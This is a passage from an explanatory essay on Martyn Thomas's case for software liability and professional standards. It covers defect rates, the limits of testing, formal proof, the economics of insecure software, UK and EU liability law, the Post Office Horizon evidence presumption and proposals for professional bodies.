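# Martyn Thomas's case for software liability and professional standards for software engineers

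## Why Thomas thinks the market leaves software faulty

Software liability is the question of who pays when a program fails and someone loses money, data or a life. For most software, the customer has long paid. Suppliers, the companies that sell or license software or products containing it, usually ask buyers to accept a licence that disclaims the supplier's responsibility for what goes wrong. Engineers, lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether the law should move that cost away from customers. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, thinks it should, and that the people who build critical systems should meet the standards of an engineering profession.

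Thomas formed these views inside the industry. In his first job, at University College London in 1969, he was soon tracing faults in IBM's operating system each time the university's mainframe crashed, sometimes several times a day. In 1983 he and David Bean founded Praxis, a company in Bath that used mathematics to specify and check commercial software. According to Gresham College's *Professor Martyn Thomas CBE*, he sold it to Deloitte & Touche in 1992, became a partner there, and set up his own consultancy in 1998, with clients that included the British air traffic service NATS. He also sat on the board of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and gave expert evidence in lawsuits over failed computer projects. Thomas (2016) reported in *How Can Software Be So Hard?* that the developers' standards and tools had serious weaknesses in every one of those lawsuits,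 though lawsuits are a skewed sample because they exclude projects that went well. From 2015 to 2018 he was Professor of Information Technology at Gresham College, which gives free public lectures in London, and his lectures there contain much of his case.

Thomas argues that software contains many defects, that most of them are avoidable at reasonable cost, and that suppliers leave them in because other people bear most of the loss. A defect, or fault, is a mistake in a program that can make it fail, give wrong results or let an attacker in.

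### How many defects there are

In his first Gresham lecture, *Should We Trust Computers?*, Thomas (2015) said that academic studies had found between 10 and 30 defects in every 1,000 lines of source code. Steve McConnell, who writes on programming practice, put the industry average at 15 to 50 faults per 1,000 delivered lines. The consultant Capers Jones found about 1 per 1,000 in products from the most quality-conscious companies in his sample, and more than 7 in products from the others. Thomas warned that these authors define faults and count lines in different ways. Still, even at Jones's best rate, a product of 50 million lines, roughly the size Thomas gave for Microsoft Windows, would contain about 50,000 faults.

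Thomas's lecture used figures from Watts Humphrey of Carnegie Mellon University, who analysed more than 8,000 programs by 810 industrial developers. The average developer introduced a fault in every 9 lines, and even the best 1% introduced one in every 100. These figures count mistakes made while writing the programs. Programmers catch many of them before delivery, so software on sale has a lower fault rate. Faults still survive in large numbers because developers introduce so many. If they introduce about 110 per 1,000 lines, a process that removes nine in ten still leaves 11.

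Humphrey's report dates from 2009, and the books by McConnell and Jones are older. A newer indicator is the public register of vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker can use. Each vulnerability gets an identifier called a CVE. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reported that on 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 of them for the year so far. A second tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

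Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Zero Day Clock points out that the register's managers have also allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, which explains part of the longer growth. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) summarises findings from Cisco's threat researchers at Talos, who expect the count to level off once AI has worked through the old code. The register therefore measures discovery. Its increase does not mean that software became twice as faulty in a year, and it cannot give a rate per 1,000 lines. But finding tens of thousands of extra flaws in existing programs is good evidence that the flaws were already there, as Thomas had been saying.

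The more serious doubt is how much the defects matter. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that has held steady. Microsoft's October 2026 release contained 1,415 advisories, and Talos knew of one that attackers had already used. The number of defects is therefore a poor measure of harm, which an argument about who should pay has to establish. Thomas would presumably answer that nobody knows in advance which 1.4% attackers will exploit. In the 2015 lecture he cited Slammer, a worm that in 2003 used a single fault in a common database product to infect more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, at a cost of over a billion dollars.

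### Whether suppliers could avoid them at reasonable cost

Many of the defects that attackers use have cheap and familiar remedies. Slammer exploited a buffer overflow, which happens when a program copies incoming data into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and a carefully built input can put the attacker's own instructions there. Programming languages that check lengths automatically prevent this. In *Cybersecurity*, Thomas (2016) reviewed buffer overflows and the other common weaknesses of websites and concluded that professional software engineering can avoid all of them. For those defects his premise is hard to dispute, at least for new code, but rewriting old code in a safer language costs a good deal more.

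Most developers rely on testing, and Thomas thinks they trust it far too much. His example is a program that holds two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates 1/(*a* − *b*). If they are equal, the program tries to divide by zero and may crash. A tester could run a million cases with different values and never trigger the fault. Suppose each variable can take any of about 4.3 billion values, as a 32-bit number can, and the tester picks both at random. They will match about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million tests have roughly one chance in 4,300 of finding the fault. A real program has hundreds of variables and thousands of calculations.

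Thomas told his audience that someone who had run those million tests would have "learnt nothing of value" about future failures. That is too strong, as he partly concedes in a footnote, which says that testers can calculate a failure probability if they draw their cases at random from the way people will really use the software. A million straight passes would then justify 95% confidence that the program fails in fewer than about 3 uses per million, because at any higher rate such a run would be less than 5% likely. That may be plenty for a payroll program, but it falls well short for a system that performs millions of critical operations. It also gives no protection against an attacker, who will look for the input that makes *a* equal to *b* instead of choosing inputs at random. Thomas adds that the statistical conditions rarely hold in practice, and that the tests must start again from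 nothing when the software or its use changes. He still wants developers to test, but he wants them to expect the tests to find nothing and to treat any fault that does turn up as a sign that something went wrong earlier.

The alternative is formal proof, a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by a computer, that a program has a stated property. SPARK, a programming language and toolset that Praxis and its successors developed, generates verification conditions, which are statements that must all be true if the program is never to fail in certain ways. In the example above, the condition is that *a* − *b* is not zero when the program reaches the division. If an earlier line makes the program skip the division whenever the two numbers are equal, the tool can prove the condition for every possible pair of values at once. If no such line exists, the proof fails and the engineer knows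 where to look.

Thomas's main evidence that formal proof works on a large program is iFACTS, a system that helps British air traffic controllers predict the paths of aircraft and spot conflicts. It has about 250,000 lines of SPARK. Altran, which developed it, had to prove more than 152,000 verification conditions. The tools proved 98.76% of them automatically, leaving about 1,900 for engineers to help with. Proving the whole system took three hours on a £2,000 desktop computer. After a change, the tools could reuse earlier proofs and finish in 15 minutes.

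In a later lecture, *Making Software 'Correct by Construction'*, Thomas (2017) explained that Altran's proof concentrated on type safety, roughly the guarantee that a program never performs an operation its data cannot support, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of a list. The proof did not cover functional correctness, which for iFACTS would include predicting flight paths properly, so a program that passed could still give wrong results.

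Thomas's claims about cost grew bolder over time. In 2015 he said that building safe and secure systems "can be expensive", but also that better software can be cheaper. By 2017 he said that developers could produce provably dependable software faster and more cheaply than most companies produce ordinary buggy software. His best evidence is a trial for the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose suppliers had complained that its higher assurance levels were too costly. Praxis's former critical systems division rebuilt the control software for a secure door, called Tokeneer, with three people working part-time over nine months. The NSA's independent assessors found no defects, and the agency concluded that the method produced code more quickly and at lower cost than traditional ones. To test whether this depended on an expert team, the NSA then gave three students short courses in the languages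 and tools and twelve weeks to add features. Nobody found defects in their work either. Academic researchers later found a small number of errors in Tokeneer that the assessors had missed.

Other results come from the people who sold the method. Hall, in *Correctness by Construction*, puts the method's defect rate below 0.1 per 1,000 lines, and Thomas cites a smart-card security system of 100,000 lines with four reported defects in its first year. These results are very good, but they come from specialist companies whose customers wanted assurance and knew how to ask for it, so they are limited evidence of what the ordinary software business could achieve.

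The standard objection is that proof takes too much skilled labour. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) cites CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Even tools that automate much of the work require logical annotations that most programmers never learned to write. While Thomas was lecturing, this objection was largely right about existing software. Engineers could prove a program if they had designed it for proof from the start, but hardly anyone had the resources to go back and prove the rest.

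Proving software correct has begun to get more practical. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that proof used to take years of expert effort and was impractical for most projects. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had its language model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs in them that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs come to 180 million lines, far more than any human team would attempt. Language models make mistakes, but this matters little because a small, trustworthy checking program rejects any invalid proof, as Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction*.

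According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to 239 points of entry into the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the code will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. As with iFACTS, the proofs don't show that the code computes the right answer. Proving that would require an exact specification of the right answer, which most software doesn't have. The objection from cost is therefore much weaker for crashes and memory errors, which include the buffer overflows that Thomas complained about most, but still fairly strong for everything else.

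### Why suppliers do not avoid them anyway

Thomas's boldest claim about cost, that better software is also cheaper for the supplier, is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If it were true, suppliers would write better software for profit alone, and no new law would be needed. He could reply that most companies do not know the methods, or that retraining deters them. But his own account of the industry points to a more modest claim, which is enough to support the case for liability. On this claim, prevention adds some expense or delay for the supplier, but much less than the losses it would avert.

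Thomas said in an interview, Archives of IT's *Martyn Thomas CBE* (2018), that companies make money in software by getting a product to market quickly and winning market share. They have "no real commercial motivation" to remove exploitable defects, because they do not bear the consequences when someone attacks their customers. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Schneier's *Information Security and Externalities* explains that a company weighs the drawbacks of making software more secure (more developers, fewer features, a later launch) against the harm insecure software does to the company itself (patches, some bad press and perhaps a few lost sales). The company does not count what its customers spend or lose. The computer scientist Thimbleby points out that the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million PCs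 in July 2024, licensed its software "as is".

This account does not explain why companies that sell faulty software stay in business. If customers knew that one product would cost them £10m in losses and another nothing, they would pay more for the safe one, and the supplier of the faulty one would lose sales. Thomas compares software with locks, arguing that a company that sold locks that were easy to defeat would soon go out of business.

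The usual explanation is the "market for lemons", an idea for which the economist George Akerlof won a Nobel prize. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will not pay extra for a good one, since it might be a bad one (a lemon). Sellers of good products then cannot recover the cost of quality, so they lower their quality or leave the market. Security fits this pattern well because buyers cannot inspect it before the purchase, and often cannot afterwards. Thomas referred to this line of thought on an engineers' mailing list. Thomas (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use" [Measuring Software]*, wrote that liability at company level "makes good sense" and sent readers to the work of Ross Anderson, who brought economic reasoning into the study of computer security. Some victims, such as patients whose records a hospital's software exposes, never had a choice of product, so their losses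 would remain external to the sale even if every buyer were an expert.

Suppose a supplier could spend £2m to prevent defects that would otherwise cost its customers an expected £10m. Prevention would produce an expected net gain of £8m overall. A supplier that considers only its own finances, however, will decide based on how much of the £10m it would have to bear.

| Who bears the £10m | Supplier's expected cost if it does nothing | Cost of prevention | Cheaper for the supplier |
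|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier bears 5%, customers the rest | £0.5m | £2m | Leave the defects in |
| Supplier bears all of it | £10m | £2m | Prevent them |
| Supplier is liable for all of it, but only one claim in ten succeeds | £1m | £2m | Leave the defects in |

The break-even point is 20%. Below that, the supplier does better by doing nothing, so a law that makes suppliers liable in principle might not change their behaviour if customers rarely win. The example assumes that only the supplier can prevent the loss. If customers could avoid the same £10m loss by spending £1m on backups, it would be wasteful to push the supplier into spending £2m.

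A defender of the present arrangement should challenge that assumption. On the day Thomas wrote his message, another engineer on the list, Pihlajasaari (2013), tentatively suggested in *Limitation of liability* that the market might already have found it efficient to shift the risk to the user. He was answering Steve Tockey, a software consultant who wanted programmers themselves to pay for damage from their defects. Pihlajasaari thought stricter liability would drive some suppliers out and raise prices, partly through insurance premiums, and might leave both suppliers and users worse off. He also observed that suppliers disclaimed liability before any of them was dominant enough to impose the practice. His argument has some merit. A customer knows what it uses a program for, how bad a failure would be and what precautions it has taken, and many people would rather have a cheap game that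 occasionally crashes.

But a long-standing arrangement is efficient only if buyers knew what they were accepting and could have bargained for something else. *Setting the Stage for a Software Liability Discussion* (2013) points out that only customers in a strong negotiating position can reliably shift risk back to the supplier, while everyone else has to accept the licence as written. On prices, Tockey (2021) replied in *Post Office Horizon System* that makers of cars, food and kitchen appliances already carry liability, and nobody complains about the added cost because reliable methods keep their exposure low. This is less reassuring about a small software company in the near term, because the makers of those goods have had generations to learn such methods.

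*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) gives some direct evidence of what suppliers do without legal compulsion. It studied fourteen warranties in which security companies voluntarily promised to pay customers if the product failed to stop an attack. The first, in 2014, offered up to $250,000, and later ones offered up to $5m. In theory, such a promise gets round the lemons problem because the seller of a bad product will have to pay out more often. Woods tested this on 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect individual computers. The five products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others 4.46. This fits the theory, but the gap is small, the median was five stars in both groups, and ratings also reflect things like customer service. The comparison also doesn't show whether offering a warranty made any product better.

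These warranties count against the claim that suppliers have no incentive to stand behind their work, but their terms are narrow. One backup company would cover a ransom paid to unlock a customer's files, but not one paid to stop criminals from publishing them. CrowdStrike was among the fourteen, but a promise to pay when the product fails to stop an attack would not help a customer whose computers the product itself had crashed. The practice has not spread far either. Even in the part of the security market where warranties are most common, products that carry one account for only 22.8% of ratings, and Woods found no security warranty for software outside the security business. On balance the study supports Thomas, because very few suppliers chose to take on the risk when they could have.

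In the 1990s, Praxis gave NATS a ten-year warranty on an air traffic information system called CDIS, promising to repair serious defects free of charge wherever the software departed from the agreed specification. Thomas recalls that NATS used the warranty only once. Promising to repair defects is a much smaller commitment than promising to pay for the consequences of a failure. NATS was also an unusually well-informed buyer. Before bidding, Praxis had sent it more than 200 detailed questions about gaps and conflicts in its requirements, which gave NATS a way to judge quality that few customers get.

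The later history of Praxis suggests that fear of liability can also hurt careful suppliers. Thomas says that once Deloitte owned the company, Deloitte's consulting partners were "terrified" that a failure in an air traffic system would land them in an American court. They told him to close the critical systems division, which did the company's most rigorous work. He persuaded them to let him sell it instead. Altran bought it, and the division went on to build iFACTS.

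## Making suppliers legally liable for defects

If suppliers leave defects in because other people bear the loss, one remedy is to make the suppliers bear it. In *Software manufacturers have little incentive to make products secure*, a letter to the *Financial Times*, Thomas (2015) called for a timetable for bringing software under "a strict, Europe-wide liability regime". He expected this to give manufacturers a reason to improve their engineering, give users reasonable redress when they suffered damage, and create demand for better programming languages and for tools that can prove software free of many common security errors. He thought the existing approach put too much of the burden on users. Organisations spend a lot of effort teaching people not to click links in emails or open attachments, even though links and attachments are meant to be clicked and opened.

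European countries already had strict liability for defective goods under a 1985 directive, so the letter is probably a call to extend that system to software.

### Four kinds of liability

Suppose a shop installs a fire alarm that contains a forgotten remote-login service with a factory-set password. An attacker logs in over the internet and switches the alarm off. A fire then injures a customer and destroys the shop's stock. English law has four ways to hold a supplier responsible.

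| Kind of liability | Who brings the case | What they must show | The supplier's likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The shop, against the company that sold it the alarm | The alarm fell short of what the contract promised | The licence excludes or caps the loss |
| Negligence | The injured customer, or the shop for its stock | The supplier failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | It took as much care as other competent suppliers |
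| Strict liability | The injured customer | The alarm was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the injury | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
| Criminal duty | A public prosecutor | The supplier exposed people to a risk | It had reduced the risk so far as is reasonably practicable |

Contract law does not help the injured customer, who never had a contract with the supplier. It does more for people who buy software for themselves. In an answer included in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), a minister confirms that digital content sold to British consumers must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose. In 2013, Thomas thought the rules the government was drafting on unfair terms in consumer contracts might make it easier to recover losses that follow from a failure, but only if consumers jointly paid for a legal challenge.

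People outside the contract can sue for negligence, but negligence law suits Thomas's purpose badly. A supplier accused of carelessness will point to normal industry practice, which Thomas thinks is poor. A court can decide that a whole industry is careless, but the claimant has to pay for experts to persuade it. Strict liability avoids that argument because the supplier's care is irrelevant, but it also makes a careful supplier liable when a defect slips through. Legal writers have argued over this choice for years, and DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), a review of the literature, found little sign of a consensus.

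Thomas wanted companies to be liable. When Tockey proposed in 2013 that programmers should pay for the damage their defects cause, Thomas replied that this was "less likely to be helpful". He did not explain why, but his account of the industry suggests a reason. The company sets the deadline, chooses the programming language, decides how much checking to pay for, and keeps the profit from an early launch. A programmer who owed £10m could not pay it, so the victims would gain little and the company would still have reason to hurry. The advantage of Tockey's idea is that programmers with something to lose might refuse to release unsafe code, but they would need some protection from being sacked for it.

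### The Health and Safety at Work Act

Thomas also argued that British law already binds many suppliers. In *A Fire Code for Software?*, on the engineers' mailing list, Thomas (2018) pointed to two sections of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses without exposing the public to risks to health or safety. Section 6 applies to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work, which would include the shop's alarm. They must make the article safe, test it, and do any research needed to find and remove risks.

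Both sections require this only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means the supplier must reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose removing the login service would cost £15,000 and prevent an expected £10,000 of harm. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify leaving it in. Under the Act, the supplier would probably have to remove it, because £15,000 is not grossly more than £10,000. If removal cost £1m, the supplier could probably leave it in.

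The burden of proof is on the supplier, which must show that it assessed the cost and benefit of going further and found the cost grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Thomas doubted that many developers of safety-related systems could do this. When another engineer asked for examples of a good defence, he replied that one is hard to mount, that most defendants the Health and Safety Executive prosecutes plead guilty, and that the conviction rate is in the high nineties. Several fines in 2017 exceeded £1m, and in a few cases people went to prison.

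Yet Thomas, a former member of that regulator's board, knew of no prosecution or damages claim that had used these duties after an accident blamed on software, and he asked the list for examples. The conviction rate is therefore a poor guide to how a software case would go, since prosecutors choose cases they expect to win and had apparently never chosen one of these. The Act is also narrower than the problem Thomas wanted to solve. It protects health and safety, so it does not cover stolen records or lost trade. A program sold on its own may not count as an "article", and a breach of these general duties does not in itself entitle a victim to sue. His argument is a good one for safety-critical equipment that contains software, but weaker for other software.

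### Who answers for a component

Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist at Bielefeld University, doubted the Act would cover equipment manufacturers. He had warned the list that supply chains made it "fiendishly complicated" to assign responsibility, and that trying might just produce bigger legal departments and higher prices.

Ladkin's *A Fire Code for Software?* (2018) considered the possibilities after an attack on an industrial plant. If researchers discovered the vulnerability after the equipment was made, the maker could say it was not reasonably foreseeable. If the vulnerability was already known, then either the integrator (the company that assembled the system) or the plant's operator had knowingly installed vulnerable equipment, or somebody had analysed the threats badly. Ladkin thought this analysis was not the maker's job either, but that looks weak because section 6 tells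 makers to do their own testing and research.

He also objected that the Act's comparison of costs and benefits needs probabilities, which nobody can sensibly assign to a malicious attack. This is a real problem for the test, but it may hurt suppliers more than prosecutors, because the supplier has to prove that a further precaution was not worth taking. Guarding against the risk from a factory-set password is so cheap that a rough guess at the probability would be enough.

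Ladkin then imagined a maker that tells its customer that a device has a four-letter password. If an attacker guesses it and someone gets hurt, he said, the customer is to blame for using the device inappropriately. Thomas agreed but offered a different example, in which the maker sells an alarm built from bought-in components, such as the Linux operating system, and does not mention that the alarm contains Telnet, an old remote-login service, with a default password. The maker may not know this itself. Thomas wrote that if an attack through that service had bad consequences, he would rather be the expert witness for the prosecution than for the defence.

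Ladkin replied that a maker might discharge its duty by regularly sending customers lists of newly discovered vulnerabilities and telling them what to disable. Or it might have bought its Linux from a specialist, checked it with due diligence, and obtained a contract promising that the flaw was absent, in which case the specialist would be at fault. Only a maker that had adapted Linux itself and missed a known flaw would clearly be liable. Ladkin concluded that Thomas needed something like strict liability, but that it might be too crude. Strict liability had worked in commercial aviation for about ninety years, but under civil rather than criminal law.

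Thomas accepted part of this. A supplier's duty might pass to its customers if it warned them effectively and as soon as reasonably practicable, but a court would have to decide, and suppliers would first have to start making regular, detailed disclosures. He asked what would happen if the flaw in bought-in software were in a radio that merely shared a communications channel with the safety-critical parts. He agreed that the legal duty would typically fall on an integrator. He conceded that as lawsuits moved down the supply chain, liability might end up with "the supplier who has the worst lawyers", and that a case could be very costly even for a company that won.

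That concession matters because liability improves software only if it falls on a company that could have prevented the defect. An integrator that can reliably push its losses onto a small component maker has less reason to choose components carefully, and may get a better return from spending on lawyers than on engineers. One solution is to let victims claim against the integrator, which could then recover what it can from its suppliers. Integrators would then have a reason to demand evidence of quality before they buy, which is the kind of market Thomas hoped for in 2015. They could still impose harsh contract terms on smaller suppliers.

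Open-source software makes the problem harder because volunteers write much of it and give it away. They have no revenue from which to pay claims or buy insurance, and do not know who uses their code. In October 2018 another engineer on the list suggested that developers mark their source code as not warranted for safety or security uses without consulting the author. Thomas (2018), in *Personal and corporate liabilities*, suggested the stronger wording "forbidden for use in". Such a ban would make clear that an integrator who ignored it was responsible, but it conflicts with the usual terms of open-source licences, which allow any use. The British government took a simpler approach in its draft code of practice for software vendors. According to techUK's *Government seeks views on code of practice*, open-source maintainers have no formal commitment to keep the code secure, and that work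 falls to the users or companies that adopt it. This seems right, since a company that uses free code in an alarm is paid for the alarm.

### Does it matter whether the software caused the accident?

In a November 2013 discussion of alleged faults in car software, Thomas posted a story he described as purely fictional. A manufacturer puts very badly written software into a product that could injure or kill. An accident happens, of a kind the software could have caused. The manufacturer suffers serious penalties, vows to do better and changes its methods, and other companies heed the warning. Thomas thought most or all of these benefits might never have followed if someone had found the bad software without an accident and a finding of liability, and he asked, "Why would I care whether the bad software did actually cause the accident?"

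In *A discursion stimulated by recent discussions of alleged safety-critical software faults*, Ellims (2013) replied by asking whether bad software was the whole cause of these events or just the most obvious sign of deeper problems. If it was only a sign, new programming methods might not fix those problems.

Suppose a company's product is involved in 100 accidents a year, each costing £1m, and bad software causes 10 of them. If courts identified causes correctly, the company would pay £10m a year, and fixing the software would save it that amount, which equals the harm prevented. In Thomas's story, a company with bad software pays for any accident the software could have caused. If that covers all 100, fixing the software saves £100m. This is a very powerful incentive, but it could also justify spending £90m to prevent £10m of harm, or abandoning the product. If courts instead charged for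 every accident regardless of the software's quality, fixing the software would again save only £10m, and a company with perfect software would still pay £90m a year for accidents it did not cause.

So ignoring the cause adds deterrence only when courts can tell good software from bad. Courts that can do so could penalise bad software directly, without blaming it for an accident that may have had another cause. That would be fairer to the company, and investigators would still have a reason to look for the real cause. The 1974 Act already works this way, because the offence is exposing people to a risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. In his story, which he presented as a daydream and not as a proposal, Thomas shrewdly observes that companies and regulators often act only after an accident. But the story is hard to defend as a rule for deciding who should pay compensation.

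### Proving that a computer was wrong

Even under strict liability, a claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, and the supplier holds most of the evidence. A similar problem arises in English criminal law. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require proof that a computer was working properly before a court could rely on its output. According to Computer Weekly, Parliament replaced this requirement with a rule recommended by the Law Commission, an official law reform body. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is explicit evidence that it was not.

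The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, for shortfalls in their accounts. It relied on records from Horizon, an accounting system that had faults. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, wrote that around 900 convictions were open to review. He wrote that the Post Office knew Horizon was unreliable and did not disclose hundreds of thousands of error records until 2019. Without those records, the defendants had no way to show what had gone wrong.

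The lawyer and legal commentator Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, defends presumptions in general because they keep cases manageable and a court will drop one when it sees evidence to the contrary. Without any presumption, a defendant could demand proof that every till and phone system involved in a case had worked. But the right to rebut a presumption is of little use to someone who cannot get the evidence. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* makes this point about Horizon, where defendants could not readily see the effects of the bugs.

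A system can also be very reliable overall and still be poor evidence in the cases that reach court. Suppose a system gets 9,999 of every 10,000 branch accounts right and shows a false shortfall in the other one, and that one subpostmaster in 10,000 steals. A presumption that the system is correct will be right for 99.99% of accounts. But the Post Office prosecutes only where there is a shortfall, and about half the shortfalls would be the computer's mistake.

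Thomas helped make the case against the legal presumption that computers operate correctly. He co-wrote *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020), which compared the presumption with the old section 69. He and nine others also wrote a briefing note, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bohm, Christie and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle describes the consequences as "unforeseen and unjust". In January 2025 the government opened a twelve-week call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Ministry of Justice, 2025). It has closed, but as of September 2026 no reform appears to have followed. The call concerned only criminal trials in England and Wales, so a change would not directly help someone suing a supplier.

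### How far the law has moved

The European Union has now done much of what Thomas asked for in 2015, although there is no evidence that his letter played a part. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, lists software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

The injured customer in the alarm example would have a strong claim under it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account. The alarm's manufacturer is liable for the Linux component it chose to build in, and a commercial supplier of that component can be liable too. The customer can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then settle their shares between themselves. The attacker's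 involvement does not reduce the supplier's liability, and no licence term can exclude that liability. A small software company can agree in advance with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not recover the compensation from it. This gives some protection to the supplier with the weakest legal team, if it can negotiate that term.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. Suppliers can rebut these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving that nobody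 could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though this defence would rarely cover a default password or a buffer overflow.

The directive's main limit is that it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property and data used purely for professional purposes, so the shop would get nothing for its stock. Businesses that lose money when an update crashes their computers would also get nothing, and they bear a large part of the cost that Thomas complained about.

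The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) instead places duties on manufacturers before anything goes wrong. They must assess a product's security risks, design it to meet set requirements and deal with vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use it, normally at least five years. When they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. They must also take care when they build in other people's components, including free ones. Both laws exempt volunteers who publish open-source code outside any commercial activity.

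Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to NASK's *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024). The Record's *Software companies must be held liable for British economic security, say MPs* reports that regulators will be able to fine companies up to 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, but that the Act creates no EU-wide right to compensation. The Act could still help claimants indirectly, because under the liability directive a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

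Britain, which has left the EU, has done less. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee called for liability for software developers in *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2025), published that November after a series of cyberattacks on British companies. One victim, the retailer M&S, reported losses of £300m, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Report Proposes Liability For Software Provider Insecurity*. The committee's actual recommendation was more modest than "liability" suggests. It wanted the government to turn its voluntary code for software vendors, the 14 principles in DSIT's *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025), into a legal requirement with penalties. Penalties go to the state, so M&S would not have recovered its £300m that way. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has long argued that liability would stifle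 innovation.

The government replied in February 2026. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026), it preferred to let the market encourage companies to adopt the code. It fully accepted only four of the committee's 25 recommendations. The next day, the Commons was told that the committee did not think its recommendations on software standards "were really heard" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 5th February 2026*, 2026).

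A broader change may come from the Law Commission. Osborne Clarke's *UK product liability* (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's strict liability law for defective products, deals adequately with digital products. At present it is doubtful whether a program sold on its own counts as a product under the Act, so someone injured by one may have to prove negligence.

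## Professional standards for engineers who build critical systems

Liability puts pressure on companies, mostly after something has gone wrong. Thomas also wanted the people who build critical systems to be competent before they start, and to answer to a profession that could discipline them for bad work. People discussing this idea often confuse four arrangements that have quite different effects.

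| Arrangement | What it tells the public | Can someone without it do the work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | The holder once passed a course or an exam | Yes, if an employer will hire them | A computer science degree |
| Voluntary register or charter | An institution has assessed the holder's competence | Yes, but they cannot use the title | Chartered engineer in Britain |
| Code of conduct | The holder has promised to meet certain standards, and may lose membership for breaking them | Yes | The codes of the British engineering institutions |
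| Statutory licence | The law allows the holder to practise | No, or only under supervision | Queensland's register of engineers |

British doctors have all four, which may be why people confuse them, but British programmers generally need none. In an exchange included in Tockey's *qualification (of people)* (2013), Chris Hills of Phaedrus Systems pointed out that the fitter who installs a gas boiler and the electrician who wires it must both be registered, but the programmer who writes its control software does not have to be.

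### What Thomas asked for

Thomas's fullest proposal is in *Professional Issues in System Safety Engineering* (McDermid, Thomas and Redmill, 2009), a chapter of Dale and Anderson's *Safety-Critical Systems*. He and his co-authors wanted a new British professional body for system safety engineers, the people responsible for making complex systems safe. It would define what these engineers need to know, write a code of conduct and have the authority to enforce it. They also saw a need to certify engineers' competence, and worried that little stopped anyone from entering the field of safety-critical software.

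In July 2011 McDermid chaired a meeting to explore whether existing institutions, rather than a single new body, could develop common professional standards, according to *Notes from 'Safety in Engineering' Meeting* by the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS). Some engineers disliked the whole idea of a single organisation judging competence. Sandom, in *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, objected that this would make safety engineering a "closed shop", and said that most employers already took responsibility for the competence of their own safety staff.

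Thomas was more tentative about chartered status. In June 2013, after Ladkin complained on the engineers' mailing list about senior managers who lacked expertise, Thomas (2013) recalled in *qualification* that a few engineering standards require a project's chief engineer to be chartered, and added that this "might be a good start". Such a rule would affect one person per project, and he did not mention licensing programmers.

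Thomas (2014) was blunter the following February, when he posted in *Logic* nine criteria that some British professions use to decide what counts as a profession. For example, a governing body must set standards of education and discipline members for bad work, and members must stay independent of anyone who might control them. Another is that the law often reserves work to the profession to protect the public. Thomas thought software development in Britain failed all nine. This suggests he saw the lack of a statutory licence as a shortcoming, but it is not a proposal to introduce one. He gave much firmer support to a profession with an enforceable code.

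Tockey replied that most of the pieces already existed in the United States, including a guide to what software engineers should know, a code of ethics and a licensing exam, but that few working developers had heard of them.

### What a competent engineer can do

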